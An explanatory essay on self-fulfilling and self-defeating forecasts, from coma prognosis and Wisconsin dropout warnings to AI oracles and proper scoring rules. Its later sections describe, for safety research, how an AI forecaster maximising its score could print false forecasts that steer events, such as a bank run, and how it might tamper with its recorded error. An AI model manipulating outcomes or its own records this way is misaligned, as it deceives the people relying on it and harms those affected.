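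Stopping life support after a poor prognosis affects the statistics used for later prognoses. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients over Time* found that doctors stopped life support for most or nearly all patients with a poor prognosis. It also cites a large study in which the European guidelines' procedure had a false-positive rate of 0% when two kinds of test agreed. A false positive here is a patient who recovers after a poor prognosis, which can't happen once life support has been switched off. The 0% rate is therefore reassuring only to the extent that doctors kept treating patients whose tests indicated a poor outcome.

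Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many patients who died after a cardiac arrest might have recovered with continued life support. They studied 2,391 patients who were comatose on arrival at one academic hospital between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital, and 340 had a clearly poor outcome, meaning brain death or discharge while still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest, where a decision to withhold treatment might also have played a part. At least three experts from a panel of 38 reviewed each of these deaths and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if life support had continued.

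In 64% of the cases, the paper's headline figure, at least one expert put that chance at 1% or more. But all the experts on a case agreed that it was at least 1% in only 16% of the cases, and in only 14% did even one of them put it at 10% or more. The median estimate was below 1%. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic, and those who worked at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than outsiders. The study shows that specialists often disagree about cases recorded simply as deaths, but it doesn't show that most of these patients would have lived.

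The timing is more worrying, because a quarter of the withdrawals of life support for a poor neurological prognosis came within 37 hours of the cardiac arrest, while half of the patients who recovered took more than 47 hours to wake. *Distinct Trajectories of Consciousness Recovery During Targeted Temperature Management in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Survivors* reports that 12.9% of its patients woke late and that doctors couldn't distinguish them in the first 48 hours from those who never woke.

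*Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2023) reviews the literature and identifies four ways in which machine learning can create or strengthen self-fulfilling prophecies. A model can learn past doctors' mistaken beliefs, because the records it is trained on show the deaths but not all the decisions that led to them. The model's predictions and doctors' judgments can then reinforce each other. A wrong prediction can also create a new self-fulfilling prophecy that no doctor believed. And a decision that was correct when doctors made it can become a self-fulfilling prophecy once treatments improve.

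*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of this last problem. A hospital decides not to offer ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. That rules out some patients with severe lung failure who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't discover it, because none of them will be on the machine.

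Doctors have few good remedies for self-fulfilling prophecies. Radboudumc's *Bias in research on neuroprognostication* notes that clinicians consider them unavoidable, because the alternative is to keep some people alive in a state they would never have accepted. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. But Elmer and colleagues point out that doctors decide whose life support to withdraw using the same clinical signs as the model, so excluding those patients leaves an unrepresentative sample.

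### Low-risk forecasts and heeded warnings

A forecast that a patient will do well can be dangerous too. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) recounts a well-known case from Pittsburgh in the 1990s. Researchers built a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit the high-risk ones and treat the rest at home. The model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. In the records, these patients had died less often than average because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had followed the model, they would have sent these patients home, and many more of them would presumably have died.

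Here the prediction of survival would have been self-defeating. Tests on the old records would not have exposed the danger, because the model's predictions were correct for those patients. Zezulka and Genin argue that such a mistake is at least easier to discover than a self-fulfilling forecast of death, because patients predicted to survive start dying. When a hospital withholds care from patients with a poor prognosis and they die, the forecasts appear accurate.

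Forecasters can also look wrong because people listened to them. In March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London forecast about 510,000 deaths from Covid-19 in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public did anything to slow the disease. A week later the government ordered a lockdown, and far fewer people died in the first wave. The lower death toll neither refutes nor confirms the forecast, because nobody can count the deaths in a Britain that carried on as normal. Some critics nevertheless took it as proof that the model had been badly wrong. Zezulka and Genin note that even without a lockdown, people may react to an epidemic model by seeing less of one another, which makes the model's assumptions false.

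### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Forecasts about people do not always change what happens to them, and the best evidence for this comes from Wisconsin. In 2012 the state introduced the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimates each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. It uses more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and facts about the school, and labels each student low, moderate or high risk. School counsellors can look up the labels when a new class arrives. The state wants its warnings to be self-defeating, meaning that a student who gets one should receive help and become more likely to graduate.

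Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, analysed nearly a decade of data from the system, including about 215,000 students with both a forecast and a known outcome. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and just under 70% of those at high risk. The AUC was 0.80. However, the predicted probabilities of graduation were much too low. Among white students of whom 80% graduated, for example, the typical forecast was about 35%, compared with about 60% for non-white students with the same graduation rate. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached the white students first.

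To find out whether the labels had changed anything, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which treats an arbitrary cut-off as a natural experiment. The system creates a range of about 3 percentage points on either side of a student's forecast. It labels the student high risk if the whole range is below 78.5%, low risk if it is all above, and moderate risk otherwise. A student with a forecast of 75.4% gets the high-risk label, and one with 75.6% gets the moderate one. The two students are practically identical, but the state recommends that schools attend to the first before the second. If graduation rates jump between these two forecasts, the likely cause is the label and whatever the school did about it.

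The researchers compared 1,888 students close to this line, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. The high-risk label appeared to raise the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, so the data are compatible with either a substantial benefit or no effect. The estimated effect of a moderate-risk label, compared with a low-risk one, was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

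A large effect from a label alone would have been surprising, because it would have been about as good as moving a student from a below-average school to a well above-average one. About two-thirds of districts regularly used the system, but that doesn't show they acted on its forecasts. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for responding to the scores and didn't systematically record how schools responded. The paper gives 2023 as the system's last year.

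Some former students feared that the labels were self-fulfilling. Kennise Perry, who thought her schools had probably considered her high risk, objected in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) that "you're already labeling them". The graduation rate of high-risk students was about 27 points lower than that of low-risk students. If the effect of a label is similar for all students, the labels caused less than a fifth of that gap, because the two intervals allow at most 2.0 points of harm for one step up in risk and 2.7 for the other. But the comparison covers only students near a cut-off, and a label might do more harm to students with very low scores.

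Students with a 35% forecast graduate at a rate of 80%. Most of that 45-point gap must be forecasting error rather than the result of schools acting on the warning and helping those students, because the measured effect of a label is about 5 points and almost certainly no more than 12.

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needed individual forecasts at all. Facts about schools and districts predicted dropout almost as well as the full set of student data, and five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup that targeting whole schools would be a "much more actionable way" to improve graduation. The team's calculations suggest that this would help at least as many students as targeting individuals, for any effect size within the estimated range. They caution that this result depends on how segregated Wisconsin is.

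### What old records leave out

The Wisconsin researchers could have learned little about the predictions' influence if there had not happened to be a cut-off. Records show what happened to a person after one decision, but not what would have happened after a different one. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital's later records show that 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive without treatment. They would show the same figure if radiotherapy were useless for those patients, in which case the model would have spared them the side effects and harmed nobody. More records of the same kind won't help, because they will all lack the same information.

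The hospital could compare survival before and after it introduced the model. In the example, overall survival falls from 50% to 40%. But hospitals and their patients also change over time for other reasons. A new drug could hide the model's harm, or a bad winter could make a harmless model look harmful. For coma patients, researchers have looked to countries where law or custom prevents doctors from withdrawing life support. Elmer and colleagues warn that even there, doctors who expect a patient to die may treat that patient less aggressively.

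A randomised rollout avoids most of these problems. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which doctors or hospitals get access to the model, then compare outcomes for all patients of those with and without access. Randomising whole hospitals makes sense because a doctor who has seen forecasts for some patients may start to treat the others differently too.

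Suppose 20 hospitals like the one in the example take part, and half of them get the model. The researchers run the model in the other half but keep its forecasts hidden. In the hospitals without access, everyone still gets radiotherapy and 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive, as the model forecast. In the hospitals with access, 20% survive, but each of these hospitals would see only that its model had an AUC of 0.71. The hidden forecasts show how well the model predicts when it can't influence anything, and the difference in survival between the two groups shows the effect of giving hospitals the model.

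In 2014 the US Department of Education recruited 73 schools in three Midwestern states, with about 38,000 students, and randomly assigned about half of the schools to use an early-warning system. Perdomo and colleagues report that after a year, the schools with the system had slightly less chronic absenteeism, but the system had no effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system also reduced course failures in this trial. A second trial, with 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

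Both trials were too short to measure graduation, and the schools in the first one struggled to put the system into practice. Any randomised rollout measures the combined effect of a model and what staff do with it, so a disappointing result may mean that the forecasts were useless or that nobody had the time or money to respond to them.

### When influence is the purpose

Zezulka and Genin argue that in medicine and public services, the purpose of a forecast is to influence the outcome, so that influence is not a contamination that researchers need to remove. Hospitals predict deaths from pneumonia in order to prevent them. Zezulka and Genin write that we usually want forecasts of high risk to defeat themselves and forecasts of low risk to come true. If every student a dropout warning system flagged as high-risk went on to drop out, its warnings would be accurate, but it would have failed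 to keep those students in school.

On this view, one should judge a forecast at least partly by its results. But that leaves open how far forecasters should adjust their numbers to get good results. Khosrowi, a philosopher whose work Fybish and Susnjak review, worries that models designed to have desirable effects may lose their credibility. Zezulka and Genin illustrate a related objection with job training for the unemployed. Some officials want to give training places to the people at the highest risk of long-term unemployment. Others would rather help people at moderate risk, because they think those at the highest risk will stay unemployed even with training. If the forecaster adjusts the risk scores to favour one policy, the other side has no reason to trust them, and the two sides can no longer use the scores to settle their disagreement.

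They propose instead to forecast what will happen to each person with and without the training. In Swiss records, they found that caseworkers had been less likely to send high-risk workers to the most effective programmes, although those workers stood to gain the most. If so, the officials had no reason to disagree, because giving places to the people at highest risk was also the efficient choice. An ordinary risk score would have shown only that high-risk workers tended to stay unemployed, which was partly because they hadn't received the better training.

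Two forecasts per patient, one with treatment and one without, would also have prevented the mistake in the radiotherapy example. A doctor who saw 60% with or without treatment for slow-growing tumours, and 40% with treatment and 20% without for fast-growing ones, would have known whom to treat. But the hospital had been giving radiotherapy to everyone when it built its model, so it had no records of how patients fared without it.

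## A bank-run forecast scored for accuracy

The hospital in the radiotherapy example didn't know how its forecasts would change its patients' survival. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) consider a forecaster that knows exactly how people will react to anything it announces, and that aims only to maximize its expected score. They have AI in mind, particularly oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Some researchers have proposed building oracles in the hope that they would be safer than systems that pursue goals in the world. Proper scoring rules, a seemingly natural choice for training an oracle, guarantee honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event.

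One of their examples is a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces a chance of *p*, the true chance becomes

*R*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The last term is zero when *p* is 10%, 60% or 90%, so this response function has three fixed points. The newspaper could print any of these numbers about the same bank on the same day and be correct. Oesterheld and colleagues give the function but not the scores in this table, which are calculated from it.

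| Announced chance of a run | True chance after readers react | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.188 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 80% | 82.1% | 0.147 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecast of a 100% chance of a run gets the best (lowest) score. It overstates the chance by 5.4 percentage points, which adds 0.003 to the score. But a run with a 94.6% chance is easier to predict than one with a 90% chance, which subtracts 0.039. The newspaper therefore scores best by printing a false forecast that makes a run very likely, although it could have printed an accurate forecast of 10% and left the bank fairly safe.

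The newspaper can also exaggerate at the low end. Its best forecast there is about 3%, which again misses the true chance by about 5 points. This scores 0.078, worse than the 0.054 at the high end, because readers react less strongly at the low end. Lowering the forecast from 10% to 0% reduces the chance of a run by only 1.9 points, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 4.6. The calculation leaves out the cost of a run to depositors. The Brier score would give even a newspaper that printed only honest forecasts no reason to prefer 10% to 90%.

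A run would still be likely under the logarithmic score, another common scoring rule. This score depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and developers use a version of it to train language models. The penalty is infinite for calling an event certain and being wrong, so the newspaper would never print 100%. With the same response function, the newspaper's best-scoring forecast would be about 97%, which would make the true chance of a run about 94%.

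### Why an honest forecast almost never scores best

As with the lender's forecast, a small exaggeration at a fixed point costs less than it gains by making the event easier to predict. For the Brier score, each small increase in an honest forecast changes the expected score at a rate of

(1 − 2*p*) × *s*,

where *s* is the slope of the response function, meaning how far the true chance moves for each point of change in the forecast. At 90% the slope is 0.64, so raising the forecast by one point improves the score by about 0.005. At 10% the slope is 0.4, and lowering the forecast by one point improves the score by about 0.003.

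An honest forecast between 0% and 100% can score best only if this rate is zero, which requires either that people don't react to small changes in the forecast or that the honest forecast is exactly 50%, where the event is hardest to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for smooth, strictly proper scoring rules, under which honesty beats every alternative when the forecast has no influence. For a smooth response function drawn at random from a broad family, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point is zero. The theorem excludes forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, because a forecast that makes the outcome certain can be both honest and best-scoring.

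A dishonest forecast can score best even if the response isn't strong and has only one fixed point. They show that for every strictly proper rule, and every honest forecast between 0% and 100%, there is a response function whose only fixed point is that forecast but whose best-scoring forecast is a different one. The proof begins with a world where whatever the newspaper prints comes true, so every forecast is honest but some score better than others. It then weakens the response slightly. Suppose the true chance is 99% of the forecast plus 0.6 percentage points. The only honest forecast is 60%, with an expected Brier score of 0.24. If the newspaper prints 100% instead, the true chance is 99.6% and the expected score is 0.004, which is better.

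This is consistent with the older theory of scoring rules, which mostly assumes that forecasts have no influence. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had already dropped the assumption for a simpler model with two outcomes, and found that strictly proper rules don't deter a forecaster from manipulating the event. Chan also constructed a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in that model, but the model assumes that the event responds to forecasts in particular ways.

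### How wrong the best-scoring forecast can be

For the Brier score and two outcomes, a best-scoring forecast that lies between 0% and 100% satisfies

*p* − *R*(*p*) = *s*(*p* − 0.5).

The error is the slope times the forecast's distance from 50%. The lender's optimal forecast of 83.3% is 33.3 points from 50%, and a fifth of that is 6.7 points, the amount by which the forecast overstated the risk. If the optimal forecast is 0% or 100%, as it is for the bank run, the error can be smaller than this formula gives but not larger.

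So the error is at most half the steepest slope. If each percentage point of forecast changes the event's probability by at most a fifth of a point, the best-scoring forecast is at most 10 points off. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar limit for all smooth strictly proper rules. The limit is proportional to the strength of the response, and it is lower if the rule penalises small misstatements more sharply relative to what the forecaster can gain by influencing the event. For the logarithmic score, the limit is less than half as large, about 4.5 points in this example. Measuring the error in percentage points may understate the problem for rare events, since a forecast of 0.1% for an event with a 1% chance is off by less than a point but too low by a factor of ten.

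A forecast can have a small error and still greatly change the chance of the event. One of the paper's proofs uses a response function that shows this. With the numbers from the paper's illustration, the true chance of a run is 2.4% plus 97% of the forecast for forecasts up to 80%, and 80% for any higher forecast. The only honest forecast is 80%. If a newspaper prints 0% instead, the true chance is 2.4% and its expected score is 0.024, which is better than the 0.16 it would get for honesty. An auditor who compared its forecasts with the results would find an error of 2.4 points and might well be satisfied, although the run is nearly 78 points less likely than under the honest forecast. In this example the best-scoring forecast makes a run unlikely, but in the mirror image, where the honest forecast is 20%, the best-scoring forecast produces a run 97.6% of the time.

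Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with the Brier score to see how large the errors typically are. With two outcomes and a straight-line response like that of the concert's readers, the worst errors matched the theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5. At a slope of 0.4, the limit is 20 points. If the honest forecast is two-thirds, a forecaster reaches that limit by announcing 100%, which makes the true chance 80%. At slopes above 0.5, the worst error falls again because a forecast can't exceed 100% and the event follows the forecast more closely.

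They then generated 1,000 random straight-line responses for questions with five possible outcomes and searched for the best-scoring forecast for each. They stopped 52 searches that took more than two minutes, which left 948. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, with a median of 0.076. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, so overstating one outcome by 7 points and understating another by 7 gives about 0.10. The best-scoring forecast was farther from the honest forecast, at an average distance of 0.15.

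The errors depended even more on how lopsided the honest forecast was than on how strongly the forecast influenced the event. A forecaster has more to gain by exaggerating when one outcome is already the favourite. These averages describe randomly generated responses, so they don't measure how far a real forecaster would deviate. But they show that in this setting the problem isn't confined to a few contrived functions.

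### Scoring rules that nearly restore honesty

If a question has only two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as they like by choosing another proper scoring rule. Every such rule has a convex curve that gives the expected reward for an honest forecast of each probability. For the Brier score, with the sign reversed so that higher is better, the curve is a bowl with its lowest point at 50%. The curve's steepness determines what a forecaster can gain by shifting the event, and the rate at which the steepness changes determines the penalty for a misstatement. The paper uses an exponential curve, for which that rate divided by the steepness is a constant, *K*. The error of a best-scoring forecast is then at most the slope of the response divided by *K*, so a large enough *K* makes it negligible.

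This has a serious practical drawback. The steepest slope in the bank-run example is about 1.25, so keeping the error within one percentage point requires a *K* of about 125. With that value, the rule penalizes a small misstatement about a billion times as heavily when the true chance is two-thirds as when it is one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. They expect that an AI model trained on such a rule might predict much less accurately where the stakes are low. They also prove that every proper rule with such a guarantee has this defect. The imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks or as the response to the forecast gets stronger.

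Even when the forecast is nearly honest, the designer in effect decides whether there will be a run by choosing which probabilities the scoring rule favours. The exponential rule rewards an honest forecast more when the probability is higher. With a *K* of 125, the newspaper's best forecast of a run is about 91%, which is within half a percentage point of the true chance. If the designer reverses the rule to favour low probabilities, the best forecast is about 9.5%, again within half a point of the true chance.

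No strictly proper scoring rule would give 60% the highest expected score of the three honest forecasts. An honest forecast's expected score is a strictly convex function of its probability, and 60% lies between the other two fixed points, so at least one of them must score higher. For the same reason, the highest-scoring honest forecast on any question with two outcomes is always the fixed point with the highest or lowest probability.

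With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. Suppose the newspaper distinguishes between no run, a run that the bank survives and a run that sinks it. A forecast is then a point in a triangle, and the reward for honesty is a bowl-shaped surface above it. Contour lines join forecasts that would earn the same reward if they were honest. The exponential method can heavily penalise a misstatement that crosses the contours, but the penalty for one that runs along a contour depends on how sharply the contour bends. A contour that goes around the middle of the triangle can't bend sharply everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues find a nearly straight stretch and construct a response in which misstating the forecast along it moves the true probabilities to a point where the reward for honesty is higher.

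The proof shows that no scoring rule is perfect, but a good one may still exist. For weak responses, the minimum error it establishes is only about 1.3% of the response's strength. At a strength of 0.2, that is an error of 0.003, far below the average of 0.10 in the simulations with the Brier score. The best possible rule might have a larger error than this minimum, but nobody has proved that it does.

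### Fitting the forecast with the world held fixed

Designers can also keep an ordinary scoring rule and change how the forecaster uses it. Each time, the newspaper picks the forecast that would score best if the chance of a run resulting from its last forecast did not depend on what it published. Under any strictly proper rule, the best forecast equals that chance, so this procedure is the lender's retraining applied to a single number.

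Starting at 50%, the bank-run forecasts fall to 47.6%, 44.6%, 41.0% and 36.7%, and eventually settle at 10%. Starting at 70%, they rise to 71.8%, 73.8% and 75.9%, and settle at 90%. A forecast of exactly 60% would stay there, but the slope at that point is 1.225, so any small deviation grows by more than a fifth each round. Forecasts that start below 60% therefore settle at 10%, and those that start above it settle at 90%.

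The paper also describes the difference as a game. The newspaper picks a forecast to match the true chance, and a second player picks the chance that the forecast produces. If they move at the same time and the forecast is a fixed point, neither can do better by changing only their own number. If the newspaper moves first and anticipates the second player's reply, it picks 100%.

In machine learning, programmers can get the first kind of behaviour with a "stop-gradient", an instruction to treat a quantity, here the chance of a run, as constant when calculating how to adjust a model. Each adjustment moves the forecast towards the chance it has just produced, and the adjustments stop only when the two agree. With the same scoring rule and readers, training that instead tries many forecasts and reinforces the best-scoring ones would lead to the forecast of 100%. Experiments are needed to find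 out whether real training produces either kind of forecaster.

A prediction market, where traders bet on an event and the price serves as the forecast, can do something similar without any special design. Oesterheld and colleagues show that in a simple model, the price ends up close to a fixed point if each trader has only a small share of the market. A small trader can't move the price enough to profit from its effect on the event, so the trader does best by treating the chance of a run as given.

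These forecasts are honest, and the forecaster doesn't choose among the fixed points to improve its score, but its first forecast still determines which one it reaches. If a rumour leads the newspaper to start at 61%, honest corrections will take it to 90%, and Merton's sound bank will probably fail. If it starts at 59%, the bank will probably survive. Treating this as an accident may be fairer to the forecaster, but depositors could still lose their money, and anyone who can influence the first forecast can influence the result. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, warn that an oracle of this kind may still optimise outcomes to find a fixed point, which could have bad consequences. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that one could try to use it only where there is a single, desirable fixed point, which would exclude the bank-run question.

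### A range that leaves nothing to choose

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, thinks an oracle is supposed to influence what people do, because they consult it in order to act on its answer. He worries that when several answers would be honest, a capable system could learn to choose the one that brings about outcomes it favours, such as a more predictable world. Checking its answers against events wouldn't expose this, because every one of them would be true. He also objects to asking the oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer, because that describes a world the reader isn't in. His solution is for the oracle to report a set of probabilities, according to a rule that leaves it nothing to choose.

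The set must contain the true chance once people have read it, but more than one answer meets this requirement. A report of "0% to 100%" always does, and so do "10%" and "90%" on their own. Heitzig therefore adds that readers may narrow the set and act on any part of it. Whichever part they act on, the resulting chance must lie in the set, and every probability in the set must result from acting on some part of it.

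Several sets may satisfy this stricter rule, but one of them lies inside all the others. This set is called the least fixed point, and a theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that it exists. To build it, the oracle first estimates the chance of the event if it gives no forecast, and puts that number in the set. It then estimates the chance if people acted on that number, adds the result, and repeats this with every part of the growing set until nothing new appears. If the numbers approach a limit without reaching it, the set has to include the limit too. The oracle doesn't have to choose between 10% and 90%, because it starts from giving no forecast and adds only what follows from that.

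A set built this way can have gaps. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and an answer of 10%, 80% or 90% would come true if announced. The chance is 40% if the oracle gives no answer, and announcing a wide range unsettles people and moves the chance back towards 40%. The least fixed point contains every value from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. To avoid such results, Heitzig also considers requiring the answer to be a single interval. Under two conditions, this interval runs from the chance with no forecast to the fixed point reached by starting there and correcting repeatedly.

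The first condition is that a higher forecast never lowers the true chance. That holds for the bank at every forecast above about 0.7%, which is enough unless the chance of a run was already lower than that. The second is that readers react to a range no more extremely than they would to some single number in it. The bank-run example doesn't include how readers react to ranges or how likely a run would be if the newspaper printed nothing, so both are assumptions here. Suppose the second condition holds and the chance with no forecast is 50%. If people acted on a forecast of 50%, the chance of a run would be 47.6%. If they acted on 47.6%, it would be 44.6%, and so on down to 10%. The newspaper therefore prints "10% to 50%". If the chance with no forecast is 70%, it prints "70% to 90%".

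Heitzig rejects extending the interval to the nearest stable fixed point instead. If the chance with no forecast is 55%, the nearest stable point is 90%, so the newspaper would print "55% to 90%". But people who acted on 55% would produce a chance of 53.8%, which is outside the range. He takes an "even-handed" version more seriously. It is the smallest consistent answer that contains the chance with no forecast and every honest single forecast, which for the bank is "10% to 90%". Both versions follow from a fixed rule, and he thinks the designer has to choose between them. The method also works for questions with any number of outcomes, where scoring rules alone can't guarantee near-honesty.

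### The bank run in the Scientist AI programme

Heitzig proposes his rule as a component for Scientist AI, a research programme led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio and colleagues divide the system into a Predictor, which estimates probabilities, and a Scaffold, a procedure that calls on the Predictor and other tools and releases the outputs. According to *AI Safety* (2026), training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its predictions after deployment. In that paper's example, an AI agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences, and a separate layer compares the forecasts with safety thresholds before it permits the installation.

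Bengio and colleagues require a forecast to be a fixed point, meaning that the Predictor would still give it after allowing for the effect of releasing it. They acknowledge that there may be several fixed points, or none, and describe such forecasts as more accurate. This is true if accuracy means matching the chance of the event once the forecast is released, but not if it means the Brier score, because the false forecast of 100% scores better than all three honest ones.

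For the bank, the requirement still allows forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%. As Heitzig describes the programme, the Scaffold would choose among them using criteria that people have written in advance and auditors can inspect. One suggested criterion is the lowest predicted probability of harm. That would select 10%, which is honest and better for depositors than a range of 10% to 50%. This choice would still steer the event, but openly and under a rule that someone has approved.

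The case for Heitzig's range is stronger where people disagree about what counts as harm, because his rule doesn't require anyone to judge which outcome is less harmful. An election forecast might have two fixed points, one favouring each candidate, and no neutral official could say which was less harmful. Even in the bank example, a regulator who thought the bank was insolvent might prefer an early run to a later, larger one.

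He acknowledges that it also doesn't fit neatly into the existing design, because the Scaffold releases a single output and his method reports a set. He suggests that ranges could be useful in safety checks. If the limit for some harm is 20%, the system would allow the action given a single forecast of 10%. But a range of 10% to 50% extends above the limit, so the system would refuse the action or refer it to someone else.

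### What a range costs its readers

A depositor who would withdraw if the chance of a run were above 30% can't tell what to do from a forecast of "10% to 50%". Depositors need another rule for acting on a range, and the rule they choose changes the chance of a run. If they all act on the middle of the range, 30%, the true chance is 24.6%. If they are cautious and act on the upper end, it is 47.6%, and if they are optimistic and act on the lower end, it is 10%. The forecast is correct in every case, but a run is nearly five times as likely with cautious depositors as with optimistic ones. Heitzig's rule takes the choice away from the oracle but leaves some of it to readers, or to an editor who runs the headline "Chance of bank run as high as 50%".

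Publishing the range can also make a run more likely than publishing no forecast. If the chance of a run is 70% with no forecast and depositors act on the middle of "70% to 90%", the chance rises to 82.1%. Nobody chose that outcome, and the rule doesn't prevent it. A newspaper free to choose an honest forecast of 10% could have avoided it.

The printed range also depends on the estimate of what would happen with no forecast. If that estimate is 59%, the newspaper prints "10% to 59%", and if it is 61%, "61% to 90%". A small mistake or a small learned bias in the estimate could therefore move the whole range from one side of 60% to the other. A newspaper that publishes a forecast every day can't check the estimate against events, because it never finds out what would have happened without a forecast. Heitzig lists a broader version of this problem as an open question, since outcomes can only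 be used to check the report that the oracle actually made.

The range is narrower when the forecast has less influence. If the forecast has none, the range is a single number, the ordinary forecast. In the concert example, if the chance of a sell-out with no forecast were 50%, the range would be 50% to 60%, which is precise enough for most people deciding when to buy a ticket.

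## Whether training teaches a forecaster to steer events

In the bank-run example, the newspaper's AI prints a false forecast of 100% because it aims for the best expected score and can predict how readers will react. A real model has such an aim only if training produces one. Developers usually train a forecaster through many small adjustments, each reducing its error on a recorded outcome. It isn't obvious that this would ever teach the forecaster to influence events. Researchers have argued about the question since 2019, largely in online essays and their comments, and have run a few small experiments.

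### Why ordinary training gives no credit for influence

Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that a concert will sell out. After the concert, the training program calculates how the error would have changed if the forecast had been slightly different and the outcome the same. It then adjusts the model to reduce the error. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a different forecast would have led to a different outcome.

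When the forecast does affect the event, the expected Brier score changes with the forecast *p* at a rate of

2(*p* − *R*(*p*)) + (1 − 2*p*) × *s*,

where *R*(*p*) is the true chance after readers react and *s* is the slope of the response function. The first part comes from moving the forecast closer to the true chance or further from it, and the second from moving the event. Ordinary training uses only the first part. At 90%, the true chance of a sell-out is 75%, so the first part is 0.30 and training lowers the forecast. The second part is −0.40, which makes the total −0.10, so the model would actually score better by raising its forecast. Ordinary training nevertheless brings it down to the honest 60%, and the expected score gets worse on the way, from 0.21 to 0.24.

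Treutlein and Hudson point out that this happens even if the model trains on live questions whose outcomes its forecasts influenced. The usual gradient calculation already treats the outcome as fixed, so nobody has to add a stop-gradient.

The same reasoning applies to a choice between self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose two colleagues ask a model how their dispute will end. The model predicts a reconciliation 70% of the time and a public row 30% of the time, and whatever it predicts comes true. Ordinary training won't make the model predict rows more often, even though they may be easier to predict in detail, because about 70% of the outcomes it trains on will be reconciliations, the share it already predicts.

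A forecaster could also answer one question badly to make a later one easier. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Partial Agency* (2019) that ordinary training discourages this too. Suppose a model exaggerates a bank's troubles on Monday, and the resulting panic makes Tuesday's question about the bank easy. Training on Monday's outcome weakens the connections that produced the exaggeration. Training on Tuesday's outcome strengthens the connections that produced the right answer, which may be different ones. Even if they are the same, training may also strengthen other connections that give the easy answer equally well and were not weakened on Monday. Demski compares these other connections to parasites. By contrast, reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that lead to reward, can reinforce Monday's exaggeration because it led to success on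 Tuesday.

He calls these rough intuitions and asks whether anyone can formalise the argument. He also describes a possible exception, in which training produces an "inner optimizer", a part of the network that pursues its own goal. The credit for both days would then go to one coherent structure, and few other connections could receive credit for its strategy without helping to carry it out.

In the comments, Wei Dai objected that a model might leave later questions alone but still learn the goal of minimizing its recorded error. If it became capable enough, it could tamper with the record instead of improving its answer. Another commenter doubted that training would produce such a goal, because the model would first need a detailed understanding of the computer it runs on.

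### A forecaster that ignores its own influence

A model's forecasts can influence events even if the model ignores that influence. Stuart Armstrong, who has designed several kinds of oracle, simulated a "deluded" one that treats its forecasts as having no effect. It forecasts a number between −5 and 5. The actual number is random, but its average and spread depend on the forecast. The oracle's first forecast is random, and each later forecast is the average of the outcomes so far.

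Armstrong ran the simulation 1,000 times, with 10,000 rounds in each run. In 69.3% of the runs, the forecasts converged to a fixed point at 4. A forecast of 4 matches the average outcome, but the outcomes vary so widely that the expected squared error is 16. In the other 30.7%, the forecasts fell to the lower limit of −5 and would have fallen further without it. The average outcome there is −8, so the expected squared error is 9.

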